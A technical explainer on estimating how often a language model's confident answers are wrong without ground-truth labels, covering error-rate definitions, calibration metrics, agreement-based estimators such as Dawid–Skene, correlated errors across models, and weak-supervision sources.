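# Estimating how often a language model's confident answers are wrong without ground-truth labels

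## What a confident error is and what it means to estimate its rate

Estimating a language model's error rate without ground-truth labels means working out how often its answers are wrong when nobody has checked them. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. A ground-truth label is a verified record of the correct answer to a question, or of whether a particular answer is correct. With labels, an evaluator can give the model a few thousand questions with known answers and count the mistakes. Labels are mostly missing once people use the model for real work, because the questions are new and often only a specialist could check the answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting fresh labels in a new setting as "prohibitively expensive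 and time-consuming", and that paper is about classifiers, which output only a single category.

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model states without expressing doubt. A model can instead abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", which may be unhelpful but gives the reader nothing false to act on. Many papers call confident errors hallucinations, though that word also covers text that departs from a document the model was supposed to summarise.

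### Errors per answer and errors per question

Write x for a question, Y for its true answer and A for what the model returns, with the symbol ⊥ standing for an abstention. Whoever runs the model sees x and A but not Y. The confident-error rate is

P(A ≠ Y | A ≠ ⊥),

the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the model gave one. The probability runs over some population of questions, so the rate belongs to a model together with the questions people put to it. The same model can have one rate on school geography and quite another on the founding dates of Colombian towns.

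The share of all questions that end in a wrong answer, P(A ≠ Y and A ≠ ⊥), differs from the confident-error rate. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, abstains on 200 and answers 800, and 120 of the answers are wrong. The confident-error rate is 120/800, or 15%, while the per-question rate is 120/1,000, or 12%. The per-question rate equals the confident-error rate multiplied by coverage, the share of questions that the model answers: 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses the per-question rate and computes it by subtracting accuracy from the answer rate (in the example, 80% − 68% = 12%), which works because an abstention never counts as correct. Therefore, if longer computation does not raise the share of questions a model gets right, every additional question it answers adds an error.

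Another widely used denominator is the number of replies that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by this number to get its "hallucination rate". In the example, that gives 120/320, or 37.5%. This rate is useful for describing how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but the chance that a randomly chosen one of the 800 answers is wrong is still 15%.

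Published results show how much these rates can differ. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The confident-error rate is one minus the paper's "correct given attempted" metric. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, on a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B on questions about named entities. The table gives rates calculated from the shares published in these papers.

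| Model | Questions answered | Wrong, per question | Wrong, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 16.3% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.5% | 58.7% | 60.2% |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were wrong equally often when they answered. Yet GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 44% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 to only 16%, because Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two thirds of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both got 38.8% of the questions right. Llama's error rate is 29 points lower than Gemma's when measured per question but 17 points lower when measured per answer, so a good part of its apparent advantage comes from dividing by questions instead of answers.

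The distinction still matters for newer models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score, correct minus incorrect, of 46, so it answers about 22% of the questions incorrectly. The other 10% are partial answers or abstentions, so its error rate per answer is between 22% and 24%. Its hallucination rate, as the benchmark defines it, is about 69%.

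### When a hedge counts as an answer

Models often hedge instead of answering plainly or abstaining, writing that something is probably so or that they are not certain. Suppose that 100 of the 800 answers are hedged and that 50 of those 100 are wrong. If hedged answers count as answers, the error rate stays at 120/800, or 15%. If they count as abstentions, 700 answers remain with 70 errors, and the rate falls to 10%. The choice changes the rate only because the hedged answers are wrong more often than the rest. Excluding the hedged errors but leaving the hedged answers in the denominator gives 70/800, or 8.75%, which is incorrect under either convention.

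Graders treat hedged answers differently. Wei and colleagues mark a reply as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. When the question is who scored in a football match, a reply that names the right player but adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is marked incorrect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has its grader ignore all linguistic cues and treat even a random guess as an attempt, while the SimpleQA grader in *Cortex* (2026) marks uncertain or vague replies as "not attempted". Haas and colleagues allow a reply to hedge and mention several candidates if it finally commits to one, which the grader then judges. A reply that never commits counts as not attempted. They wanted to stop a model from getting credit by listing guesses until one of them is right.

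Under a strict definition of "confident error", hedged answers count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the error rate. Many published rates follow other rules, so two rates are comparable only if their graders treat hedges the same way. All 800 answers discussed below are unhedged.

### From free text to a set of possible answers

A ≠ Y makes sense only if A and Y are the same kind of object, but a language model returns text. In *Pareto Optimal Learning for Estimating Large Language Model Errors*, Zhao, Preston and colleagues (2023) therefore use a mapping Q from free text to a finite set, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or a list of diseases. The model's answer is then A = Q(text). Their prompts allow the model to reply "unsure", and they estimate error only where it gives an explicit answer.

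For a multiple-choice question, Q just reads off the letter. For an open question, it has to group strings by meaning, so that "Malia and Sasha" and "sasha and malia obama" map to the same element, and how it groups them affects what counts as an error. For example, one SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served worldwide in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The original grader marked a reply of 8,333 as incorrect. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365 to the reference, which made the same reply correct. Jackson and colleagues instead add a category for partially correct answers, such as a reply of "25" where the reference value is 24.8. Anyone who wants a single error rate from their grades must then decide whether partially correct answers count as errors.

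Wei and colleagues limited the problem by using only questions with one indisputable answer that would not change over time, so they asked "which city" rather than "where". They restricted themselves to short answers because a long completion can contain dozens of factual claims. Q does not work for long completions, since no finite list covers the possible essays on a subject, and two essays may agree on eleven points and differ on a twelfth.

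A long response can be scored by whether it contains any error at all. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) do this by default in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, and note that the same methods could score single sentences. If each response makes 20 claims, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, then about 33% of responses (1 − 0.98²⁰) will contain at least one false claim. Scoring claims separately avoids this inflation but requires a rule for where one claim ends and the next begins. Even the short questions in SimpleQA Verified draw long replies. When Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times, they found that added detail, approximate numbers and soft refusals repeatedly caused inconsistent grades, and they told the grader to judge only the part of the reply that directly answers the question.

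### Risk scores and the rate they imply

Given Q, each answer is either right or wrong. Let Z equal 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of Z over the answers is the share that is wrong. We could calculate this share directly if we knew Z for every answer, but computing Z requires Y. In the single-author preprint *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Gumaan (2025) averages a similar indicator into a "hallucination risk" and has to assume an oracle that supplies the truthful output.

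A risk indicator function r(x, A) stands in for Z. It can score each answer from 0 to 1 without access to Y, and the score is supposed to equal the probability that the answer is wrong. A score of 0.2 means an estimated 20% chance of error, not that one-fifth of the answer is wrong. Valentin and colleagues explain that the true label of a particular output is fixed, and the probability expresses the remaining uncertainty about it. One such function is Zhao and colleagues' POLAR score, which is based on a comparison with outside sources.

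*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) distinguishes two tasks that require r: estimating a model's overall accuracy on a batch and finding the individual items it got wrong. Estimating overall accuracy requires scores with the right average, while finding errors requires scores that are higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A function can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

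The property that makes the average come out right is calibration. A risk indicator function is calibrated on the answers if, for every value t that it takes,

P(A ≠ Y | r(x, A) = t, A ≠ ⊥) = t.

Of the answers with a risk of 0.2, one in five is wrong. Averaging both sides over the scores, by the law of total expectation, gives

E[r | A ≠ ⊥] = E[ P(A ≠ Y | r, A ≠ ⊥) | A ≠ ⊥ ] = P(A ≠ Y | A ≠ ⊥).

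So the mean risk over the answers equals the confident-error rate. For example, suppose a calibrated function gives 600 of the 800 answers a risk of 0.1 and the other 200 a risk of 0.3. The expected number of errors is 60 in each group, or 120 in total, which is 15% of the answers and matches the mean risk of 0.15. In a finite batch, the actual share of wrong answers varies by chance. If errors occur independently, its standard deviation around the mean risk is about 1.2 percentage points in this example.

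The condition A ≠ ⊥ matters in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) asked fourteen models to report a confidence after each reply, and to report 0 if they gave no substantive answer. The share of abstentions followed by exactly 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across the models. Some models reported 0.95 or higher after declining, plausibly because they were confident in the decision to decline. That confidence is not about whether an answer is correct, so including it in a calibration measurement makes the result meaningless. The paper therefore measures calibration only on substantive answers.

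### The same 800 answers under four measures

Few scores are calibrated without adjustment. Suppose another risk indicator function sorts the 800 answers into two groups, and assume for now that someone has checked them all.

| Predicted risk | Answers | Mean predicted risk | Wrong answers | Actual error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 0.05 | 60 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| High | 300 | 0.25 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

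The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between predicted and actual error rates, weighted by group size. Here it is (500/800) × 0.07 + (300/800) × 0.05 = 0.0625. An ECE of zero means the predicted and actual rates are equal in every group.

The predicted overall rate is (500 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.25)/800 = 0.125, or 12.5%, against a true 15%. The overall estimate is off by 2.5 points, less than the ECE of 6.25 points, because the function understates the risk of the low group and overstates that of the high group, so the mispredictions partly cancel. They would cancel completely if the function gave the 500 answers a risk of 0.18 and the 300 answers a risk of 0.10. It would then predict exactly 15% overall, but with an ECE of 0.075 and the groups in the wrong order. The error in the overall rate can never exceed the ECE. The ECE also depends on the grouping. Putting all 800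 answers in a single group would reduce the original function's ECE to 0.025 without improving its scores.

AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. There are 120 × 680 = 81,600 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. If each answer's score is its group's mean, the wrong answer scores higher in 60 × 440 = 26,400 pairs and ties in 40,800, so the AUROC is (26,400 + 20,400)/81,600, or about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

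AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked, so a function can have a perfect AUROC and still estimate the error rate badly. If a function assigns a risk of 0.02 to each of the 120 wrong answers and 0.01 to each of the 680 right answers, every wrong answer ranks above every right one and the AUROC is 1. But the mean risk is 1.15%, while the true error rate is 15%. Conversely, a function that assigns 0.15 to every answer is calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for finding the errors.

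Coverage in the example is 80%. Withholding answers with a risk score above, say, 0.1 would leave the 500 low-risk answers and reduce coverage to 50% of the original 1,000 questions. The remaining answers would have a predicted error rate of 5% and an actual error rate of 12%. Coverage can be calculated from the model's replies alone, but ECE and AUROC also require knowing which answers are wrong. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, fit their scores without ground-truth labels but use test-set labels to compute ECE.

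### Why the outputs alone do not determine the rate

Without the checks, we have only a record of 800 questions, the model's answers and perhaps some scores. For any k from 0 to 800, the true answers could differ from the model's on k of the questions and match on the rest, giving an error rate of k/800. The rate could be 0%, 15% or 100%, and the record would be the same. Scores computed from the questions and the model's outputs do not help, because they too stay the same whatever the true answers are.

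The record alone cannot rule out these suppositions, even though most of them seem absurd. The model is surely right about the capital of France, but we conclude this from knowing the true answer or from believing that models get easy questions right, and neither is part of the record.

Adding a second model only slightly narrows the range of possible error rates. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two experts who disagree cannot both be entirely correct, whereas complete agreement rules out no possible evaluation of either. If a second model contradicts the first on 80 of the 800 questions, the two have made at least 80 errors between them. But all 80 may be the second model's, and both models may be wrong on the 720 questions where they agree.

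Labelled data from another setting does not remove the difficulty either. Garg and colleagues consider the case where the labelled source and the distribution of inputs in the new setting are fully known, but the new setting has no labels. They prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting is identifiable if and only if this information and the assumptions together determine how the true labels depend on the inputs. They also construct a case in which the same data fit two standard assumptions about how the settings differ, but each assumption implies a different error rate, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other.

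Every label-free estimate therefore adds a premise, stated or not, that ties outputs to truth. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the idea that classifiers that agree are more likely to be correct. Zhao and colleagues assume that each of their sources does better than a random guess. Unlabelled outputs can sometimes contradict such a premise, but they cannot confirm it, because whether it holds for a given batch of questions depends on whether the unchecked answers are correct.

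## What agreement between models reveals about error

One way to tie outputs to truth is to assume that different models make their mistakes independently. If they do, the rate at which several models contradict one another shows how often each is wrong. In 1979, Dawid and Skene used this idea in a method for estimating the error rates of several observers who had judged the same cases, when nobody knew the correct judgements.

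### The true label as a hidden variable

Dawid and Skene's model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities π_ij that the annotator chooses label j when the true label is i. For yes/no questions, two probabilities determine the matrix: the chance of answering yes when the correct answer is yes, and the chance of answering no when the correct answer is no. An annotator can be a person, a language model or, as in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), one model under a particular prompt.

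Since the true labels are unknown, the method estimates them together with the matrices using expectation–maximisation, an algorithm that starts from a guess and alternates two steps. The E-step uses the current matrices and the votes to compute the probability of each possible true label for every item. The M-step treats those probabilities as fractional labels and re-estimates the matrices. For example, an item with a 0.9 probability of being a yes counts as nine-tenths of a yes when the algorithm estimates how often an annotator recognises a yes. The steps repeat until the matrices stop changing.

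The method needs two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent given the truth. Once we know that the right answer is yes, learning that one annotator missed it must not change the probability that another did. This assumption fails when annotators share misconceptions or when some questions are hard for everyone.

The second assumption is that annotators do better than chance. Without it, the votes fit two explanations equally well, because swapping every hidden label and replacing each error rate e with 1 − e leaves the probability of every pattern of votes unchanged. For example, annotators with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% are indistinguishable from annotators with error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Implementations choose between the two explanations by convention. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts every accuracy between 0.5 and 1, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*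 (2026) picks the explanation that agrees better with the majority vote.

### Three models and three agreement rates

For three models and yes/no questions, the error rates follow from a short calculation if errors are symmetric, meaning that each model is wrong equally often whether the truth is yes or no. Let e_i be the error rate of model i. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so under independence their agreement rate is

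a_ij = (1 − e_i)(1 − e_j) + e_i e_j.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a product:

c_ij = 2a_ij − 1 = (1 − 2e_i)(1 − 2e_j).

The factor 1 − 2e_i is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a coin toss. Multiplying c_12 by c_13 and dividing by c_23 cancels the factors for models 2 and 3 and leaves the square of the factor for model 1, so

1 − 2e_1 = √(c_12 c_13 / c_23).

Taking the positive root uses the assumption that the model does better than chance.

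Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c_12 = 0.48, c_13 = 0.32 and c_23 = 0.24. The square root of 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 is 0.8, which gives e_1 = 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for model 2 and 30% for model 3, without using any ground-truth labels.

The estimate is noisier than a direct count. With 800 questions, its standard error for model 1 is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points if someone had checked all 800 answers. The estimate also covers only the questions that all three models answered.

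The error rates also give the probability that each answer is wrong. When models 2 and 3 both agree with model 1, either all three are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or all three are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006. The probability that model 1's answer is wrong is therefore 0.006/0.510, or 1.2%. When both contradict model 1, that probability is 51%. These probabilities are calibrated if the assumptions hold.

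Open questions need one more step because two wrong answers may differ. An evaluator can ask several language models, called judge models, whether each answer is correct and treat their verdicts as the yes/no votes. The hidden label is then whether the answer is wrong, and the estimated frequency of wrong answers is the estimate of the confident-error rate.

### What a shared mistake does to the formula

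If all three models give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions and behave as before on the rest, model 1's true error rate rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%. The agreement rates also rise, to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. With these rates, the formula gives 9.6% for model 1, so the estimate falls slightly even though the true error rate almost doubles. For models 2 and 3, the formula gives 17.1% and 26.0%, while the true rates are 28% and 37%.

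The damage to the individual risk scores is almost all in one place:

| Models that agree with model 1 | Share of questions | Estimated risk for model 1 | Actual risk for model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55.9% | 0.8% | 18.9% |
| Model 2 only | 20.7% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Model 3 only | 13.5% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Neither | 9.9% | 59.4% | 50.9% |

The unanimous answers look safest, but they contain more than half of model 1's errors. Simpler scores also miss unanimous errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* notes that vote entropy, which is highest when a panel splits evenly, is zero when the panel is unanimous, even if the panel is wrong.

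More data would not help. Suppose all three models were right together, instead of wrong together, on the special 10% of questions. The agreement rates would be exactly the same, but model 1's error rate would be 9% instead of 19%. Any method that uses only agreement has to give the same estimate in both cases.

### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. In a third dataset, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings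 of a résumé with a job description, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

The match rate was higher for models that shared a developer or architecture, and also for more accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. So a panel of more accurate models makes fewer errors, but when two members are both wrong, they more often give the same wrong answer.

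The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. Whatever causes the overlap, it still violates the estimator's assumption of independence.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious objection. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions, and found that the median pair's agreement on wrong answers was 13 standard deviations above chance. Of the seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, he found that six had a mistaken key or more than one correct option. Some of the apparent shared error in such studies therefore comes from models agreeing on a correct answer, though Bradley considers these questions exceptional.

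Hard questions could also explain part of the overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) accounts for this by sorting 1,000 items into three difficulty levels, based on how much human annotators disagreed, and estimating each judge's confusion matrix at each level. Simulated judges with the same matrices then vote independently. The gap in accuracy between their majority vote and the real panel's measures the dependence that difficulty doesn't explain. The nine real judges were worth about two independent votes.

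Recent models from different companies can still agree with each other more than with human labels. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. The models chose among five diagnoses and a "not applicable" label for excerpts with too little information. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts independently, then settled their differences without seeing the models' choices. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but 0.524 to 0.597 between individual models and the human consensus. The majority vote of the three models reached 0.568 with the human consensus, no better than the best single model.

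Whatever the human label was, the most common mistake for all three models was to diagnose a gap in the pupil's understanding of the concept. They labelled 9–10% of excerpts "not applicable", while the researchers gave that label to 21%. In one excerpt the pupil's answer was cut off, and all three models confidently diagnosed a conceptual gap when they should have abstained.

The sample is small, and Cohn and colleagues deliberately over-sampled the hardest categories. The human reference labels are also disputable, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 items (kappa 0.588). All three models received the same codebook and the same 17 worked examples, so the prompt may have caused some of their shared bias. Even so, anyone who saw only the models' labels would have judged the panel reliable.

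### Where agreement has tracked accuracy

Agreement between models is a better sign of correctness on clear-cut tasks. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) compared the majority vote of eleven models from six developers with human labels on 1,000 texts from each of four public benchmarks. The models classified news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDb), types of encyclopedia entry (DBpedia-14) and the purpose of scientific citations (SciCite), which was tested with both a long and a short prompt. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of annotators, corrected for chance, and macro-F1 measures accuracy with every class weighted equally.

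| Task | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean vote entropy | Majority vote, macro-F1 | Best single model, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-14 | 0.928 | 0.442 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| IMDb | 0.909 | 0.205 | 0.952 | 0.961 |
| AG News | 0.902 | 0.388 | 0.874 | 0.913 |
| SciCite, long prompt | 0.681 | 1.108 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| SciCite, short prompt | 0.568 | 1.447 | 0.757 | 0.767 |

The order of the alphas matches the order of the accuracies. The majority vote comes close to the best single model each time, which is useful because without labels nobody knows which model is best. But the alphas do not convert into error rates. DBpedia-14 and AG News have nearly the same alpha, and both are above 0.8, which the protocol takes as a sign of strong reliability. Yet the majority vote is wrong on 1.5% of the DBpedia-14 texts and 12.6% of the AG News texts.

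The AG News results also show that a model's agreement with the majority, which de-Marcos and colleagues use to estimate its skill, can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest agreement at 97.4%, which would suggest an error rate of 2.6%, but it disagreed with the human labels on 13.8% of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked tenth of eleven in agreement but first in accuracy. Some of the gap may come from debatable human labels, since a story about a technology company can belong under business or science. On SciCite, the model closest to the consensus was also the most accurate with either prompt.

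*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) compares a language model with a much simpler "student" that represents each text as a vector and gives it the label of the most similar examples. A text counts as consistent if the language model's label matches the student's both when the language model works alone and when it is given the student's suggestion. The consistency ratio is the number of consistent texts divided by the number of inconsistent ones. Across ten datasets, the correlation between this ratio and accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model.

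The study also used the ratio to choose among four models, and this method picked the most accurate one in six of ten datasets. However, it picked Gemini 1.5 Flash in all ten, so always choosing Gemini would have scored the same. The method also needs some labels, because the student's examples come from a labelled sample equal to 5% of the data. A ratio of 4 means that 80% of texts are consistent, not that 80% are correct.

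The case for disagreement as a warning about individual answers is stronger. A common way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers match, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer passes this test. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a comparison with other models. Their score has three parts:

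- Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between the model's own responses.
- Total uncertainty (TU) is 1 minus the average similarity between its responses and those of the panel.
- Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is TU − AU, the disagreement with the panel that the model's own variability does not explain.

If a model always returns the same wrong answer, its aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is 0. If the panel's answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, total uncertainty (TU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) are both 0.7, which flags the answer as a possible error. If the whole panel returns the same wrong answer, all three scores are 0 and the error goes undetected.

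Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics. They used ten responses for each method, all from one model for aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and two from each of the five models for total uncertainty (TU). TU was better at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones and at choosing which answers to withhold. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) separated right from wrong answers most clearly where AU was low, including in the most self-consistent 5% of cases, where confident errors would otherwise go unnoticed. EU worked best on tasks with a single correct answer.

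In these tests, another language model, Llama-3-70B, judged which answers were correct. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The tests therefore probably undercount shared errors, which the method being evaluated can't detect. TU is also a ranking score, so it doesn't give a calibrated probability that an answer is wrong.

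### What can replace independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) covers panels whose errors may depend on one another in any way. Applied to judges who vote on whether answers are wrong, its first result is that the votes, like any other unlabelled outputs, are consistent with every error rate for the answers from 0 to 1. Assuming that wrong answers attract at least as many "wrong" votes as right answers do doesn't narrow this range, because the votes could still be unrelated to the truth. Under these conditions, a 95% confidence interval that is valid in every case must be the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

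The rate becomes partly knowable once outside evidence limits how badly the panel can perform. Suppose the panel flags a share w of the answers, and we know that it flags at least a share a of the wrong answers and passes at least a share b of the right ones. Then the error rate θ satisfies

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. If a panel flags 20% of the answers, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, the error rate lies between 11% and 29%. No assumption about independence enters the calculation. But a and b have to come from somewhere, normally from answers that someone has checked, so the labels return at this step.

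Other methods keep a single estimate and model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) keeps the true label as a hidden variable and adds an Ising model, which has a term for each pair of judges that makes them more or less likely to vote alike regardless of the truth. Matching votes from two near-copies of one model then no longer count as two independent pieces of evidence. *CARE* (2026) adds hidden factors other than answer quality that influence the judges' scores, and shows that leaving them out can bias the combined labels.

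These methods replace independence with an assumption about the form of the dependence. They have to separate agreement that comes from the truth from agreement that comes from something else, using only the votes. In the three-model example, a block of questions that every model gets wrong produces the same agreement as a block that every model gets right, so a model of the dependence could fit both equally well. Modeling the dependence may still be clearly better than assuming independence when only some of the judges share a bias and the others contradict them.

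*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses judges' pairwise comparisons of texts to estimate, without human labels, a ranking of the texts and the reliability of each judge. The ranking outperformed simple averaging on standard benchmarks. The estimated reliabilities correlated strongly with consistency, measured by how rarely a judge prefers text A to B, B to C and C to A. However, a perfectly consistent judge can still be biased, and a ranking does not show how many of the texts contain an error.

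### Choosing a panel and spotting shared error

Models from different developers are the obvious choice for the panel. *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, MIT's account of the disagreement study, reports that this simple approach worked better than the more complex ones the researchers tried. The results of Kim and colleagues and of Cohn and colleagues suggest that it removes only part of the overlap in the models' errors. The panel can also include a rule or a database, whose mistakes are less likely to come from the same training text.

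The models in a panel should also be of similar quality. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, had three models judge whether passages in company accounts satisfied particular accounting rules, and obtained human labels for the 8,837 cases in which the models disagreed. GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" in 95.5% of these cases and was right in only 18%. Its errors lowered the majority vote's accuracy to 64%, although Gemini 2.5 Pro alone reached 74%. The Dawid–Skene method scored the same as the majority vote. Akasukpe and colleagues attribute this to the size of the panel, since three models supply too little information to fit a full confusion matrix for each. MACE, a method that uses a single reliability number per model, reached 75%. Simpler estimators are therefore safer when there are few models. The study offers no evidence on shared errors, because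 nobody checked the 11,161 cases in which the three models agreed.

Recording which model gave which vote is also useful. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer point out that a two-to-two split means something different if the two models on one side are more reliable. When they labelled toxic text with three models, using each model's own accuracy limits roughly halved the width of the range compared with using the vote count alone.

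A fourth model makes it possible to test the independence assumption. With three models, there are always three error rates that fit the three agreement rates, provided the results fall within range. Four models have six agreement rates but only four error rates, so under independence the products c_12 c_34, c_13 c_24 and c_14 c_23 must be equal. When a fourth model with a 40% error rate is added to the earlier example, all three products are 0.038. With the 10% block of shared mistakes, they become 0.092, 0.081 and 0.077. A difference larger than chance would produce shows that the independence assumption is false, but not whether the models were wrong together or right together. The test also misses shared mistakes when the models are equally good. If four models are each wrong on 28% of questions, with 10 points of that shared, the three products are equal, but the formula estimates each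 model's error rate at 17%.

Other warning signs need no verified answers:

- The models agree with one another much more than careful people do. In the tutoring study, the gap was 0.17 to 0.19 kappa points.
- One answer dominates, or the models almost never abstain on material that is often incomplete.
- The models keep agreeing when the information needed to answer is missing.

Models can agree because they favor the same answer options regardless of the question, and this can be tested. Bradley removed the question from several multiple-choice items and asked GPT-4o to pick an option anyway, and it chose some options far more often than others. Running the same test on a whole panel would show how much of its agreement comes from such shared preferences. It would not detect a false belief that all the models picked up in training, because that belief affects their answers only when they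 see the question.

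## Estimating risk by checking answers against outside sources

A supervision source is a rule, database or other fallible source that suggests an answer to some of the questions. Agreement from a database is better evidence that a language model's answer is right than agreement from a second language model, because the database is less likely to share the first model's mistakes. In principle, estimating risk from supervision sources requires no ground-truth labels, though people often use some labels to write or tune the sources.

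### What supervision sources look like

Researchers first combined supervision sources to label training data cheaply, a practice called weak supervision. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collects 22 datasets and the sources earlier researchers had built for them. In one dataset, CDR, the task is to decide whether a passage from a medical abstract states that a certain chemical induces a certain disease. Some of its sources look up the pair in the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database. Others match phrases in the passage, and one outputs "no" if another chemical appears closer to the disease name. A source gives an answer, or fires, only when its condition holds, for instance when the database lists the pair.

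The table describes the sources for the four datasets used below. The average number of rules that fire per input follows from the average share of inputs each rule covers.

| Dataset | Task | Rules | Inputs where any rule fires | Rules firing per input | Mean accuracy of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR | Chemical induces disease, yes or no | 33 | 90.7% | 2.1 | 75.3% |
| ChemProt | Chemical–protein relation, 10 types | 26 | 85.6% | 1.5 | 46.7% |
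| SemEval | Relation between two nouns, 9 types | 164 | 100% | 1.3 | 97.7% |
| SMS | Spam or not | 73 | 40.5% | 0.5 | 97.3% |

The average ChemProt rule is wrong more than half the time, but guessing at random among the ten types would be right only 10% of the time. The SMS rules are very accurate, but most messages don't trigger any of them.

The simplest way to combine sources is a majority vote. Snorkel, a widely used weak-supervision system, instead estimates each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree, then gives more weight to the more accurate ones. FlyingSquid does this with groups of three sources, much like the three-model calculation above. Both systems have the same problem with shared mistakes. As Zhang and colleagues note, both also need to know in advance how common each answer is, and the obvious way to find out is to label a sample. In simulations, the methods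 they compared gave similar results when sources answered often, but different results when sources answered rarely or varied widely in accuracy. The choice of method therefore matters most for sources that rarely answer, like those in the table.

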